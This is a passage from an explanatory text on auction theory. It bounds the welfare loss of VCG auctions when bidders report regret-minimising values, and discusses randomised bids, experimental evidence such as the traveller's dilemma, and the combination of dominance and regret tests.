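3. *Comparing the allocations.* Let bidder *i* get *A*ᵢ from VCG and *B*ᵢ in the best allocation. By step 2, the true welfare of VCG's allocation is at least its reported welfare minus δ for each winner.
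4. VCG could instead have given each bidder the part of *B*ᵢ for which she reported the most. It maximises reported welfare, so its allocation must have at least as much reported welfare as this one.
5. By step 1, the reported welfare of this alternative is at least the true welfare of the best allocation, minus δ for each bidder who gets something in it.

An allocation cannot have more winners than bidders or items, so each of the two allocations has at most min(*n*, *m*) winners, which gives the formula.

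With two bidders, the largest possible shortfall is 4δ for any number of items. This is no smaller than the losses in the desk-and-chair example, but far smaller than the 1,021δ for ten items. If Ann and Beth both report midpoints in the ten-item auction, Ann reports 100 for everything and Beth reports 10,320, so Beth gets at least nine of the ten items. When all bidders report midpoints, each reported value is off by at most δ/2, and the general limit falls to min(*n*, *m*) × δ.

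### Reports other than midpoints

A regret-minimising report need not consist of midpoints. Chiesa and colleagues note that it may even contain values outside the candidate ranges. For example, suppose Ann values the desk and the chair at 95 to 105 each, but knows that the two together are worth exactly 200 to her.

Whatever the bidder reports, a rival can leave her with the wrong one of the two pieces, so her worst-case regret is at least 10. Reporting 100 for each piece and 200 for both achieves this minimum, but so does reporting 100 for each and 205 for both. The overstatement hurts her most when a rival wants only the chair and bids almost 105 for it. She then wins both pieces and pays almost 105 for the chair. If the desk is worth 105, the chair adds only 95, because both pieces together are worth 200, and she regrets almost 10. She already risks a regret of 10 when she wins only one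 piece, so she has no reason under the minimax test to lower her report from 205 to 200.

This freedom is limited because, by steps 1 and 2 of the proof, a bidder's report for any bundle she wins is within δ of every candidate value for that bundle. The report can still fall outside a narrow candidate range, but this bound does not grow with the number of bundles.

The guarantee weakens if bidders randomise their bids to reduce their expected regret. In the second-price auction with candidates {4, 7, 21}, a bidder who draws her bid uniformly between 4 and 21 has a largest expected regret of 4.25, half that of the midpoint bid, but she may now bid anywhere in that range. For VCG with different items, Chiesa and colleagues report that *n*² roughly replaces min(*n*, *m*) in the formula, or *n* log *n* does if adding items to a bundle never lowers its value. The shortfall still does not grow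 exponentially with the number of items.

### Would bidders minimise regret?

The rule goes back to Jürg Niehans in 1948 and Leonard Savage in 1951. It suits bidders who have no probabilities, because it compares outcomes case by case. *Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions under Limited Information* (Kasberger and Woodward, 2025) suggests that it also suits a team that must later defend its bid to a board. If a critic points out that another bid would have done better, the team can reply that the critic's bid would have done worse in a different case that was just as possible at the time.

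Some bidding in experiments fits regret minimisation. Kasberger and Woodward consider earlier experiments in which two people bid for two identical units. When both units sold at the same price, equilibrium theory predicted bids of zero for the second unit, but subjects bid more. When winners paid their own bids, theory predicted equal bids for both units, but subjects bid less for the second. Regret minimisation predicts at least the direction of both departures.

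*Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives an example from outside auctions. Two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical damaged luggage. If the claims differ, the traveller who claimed less receives that lower amount plus $2, and the other receives the lower amount minus $2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. In a contest among members of the Game Theory Society, 45 people each submitted a single claim. Three chose $2, and 33 chose $95 or more. A traveller who minimises regret claims between $96 and $100. If both travellers expect this and minimise regret again within that range, they claim $97, which was the most successful entry in the contest.

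This evidence concerns uncertainty about what others will do. *Prior-Independent Bidding Strategies for First-Price Auctions* (2025) likewise uses worst-case regret to find bids for buyers who do not know their competition. A VCG bidder who knows her own valuation does not need to know her competition, because honest reporting has zero regret whatever her rivals do. The experiments therefore do not show how people report when they are unsure of their own values for many bundles. Finding the midpoints also takes effort, since ten items require 1,023 of them, one for each bundle.

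The luggage example also shows that regret depends on which options people compare. At first, every claim from 96 to 100 has the same maximum regret, but once the travellers rule out lower claims, 97 has the lowest. By contrast, repeating the dominance test on the same player's undominated strategies removes nothing further.

### Using regret only to choose among undominated reports

A bidder might first rule out dominated reports, then choose the ones that minimise regret among those that remain. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization*, prove that applying the two tests in the opposite order leaves the same reports. In both cases, she is left with exactly the undominated reports that minimise regret among all her possible reports.

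A dominating report does at least as well in every case as the report it dominates, so its regret cannot be higher. Removing dominated reports therefore always leaves at least one report with the lowest regret. It also does not change the best payoff in each case, against which regret is measured, because some undominated report does at least as well as each report removed. The result extends to lotteries over reports if the bidder considers them both when testing for dominance and when comparing regret.

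The limit of 2 × min(*n*, *m*) × δ therefore also covers bidders who use regret only as a second step, provided all of them take that step. In the ten-item example, Beth's report already minimises regret. She reports the bottom of each range, so she may understate a bundle's value by up to δ but never overstates one, and her regret is at most δ. No report can guarantee less, because a rival can always make her choose between two bundles whose values are each uncertain by δ. Ann's report alone causes the shortfall of more than 10,000, so the limit can fail if even one bidder only avoids dominated reports.
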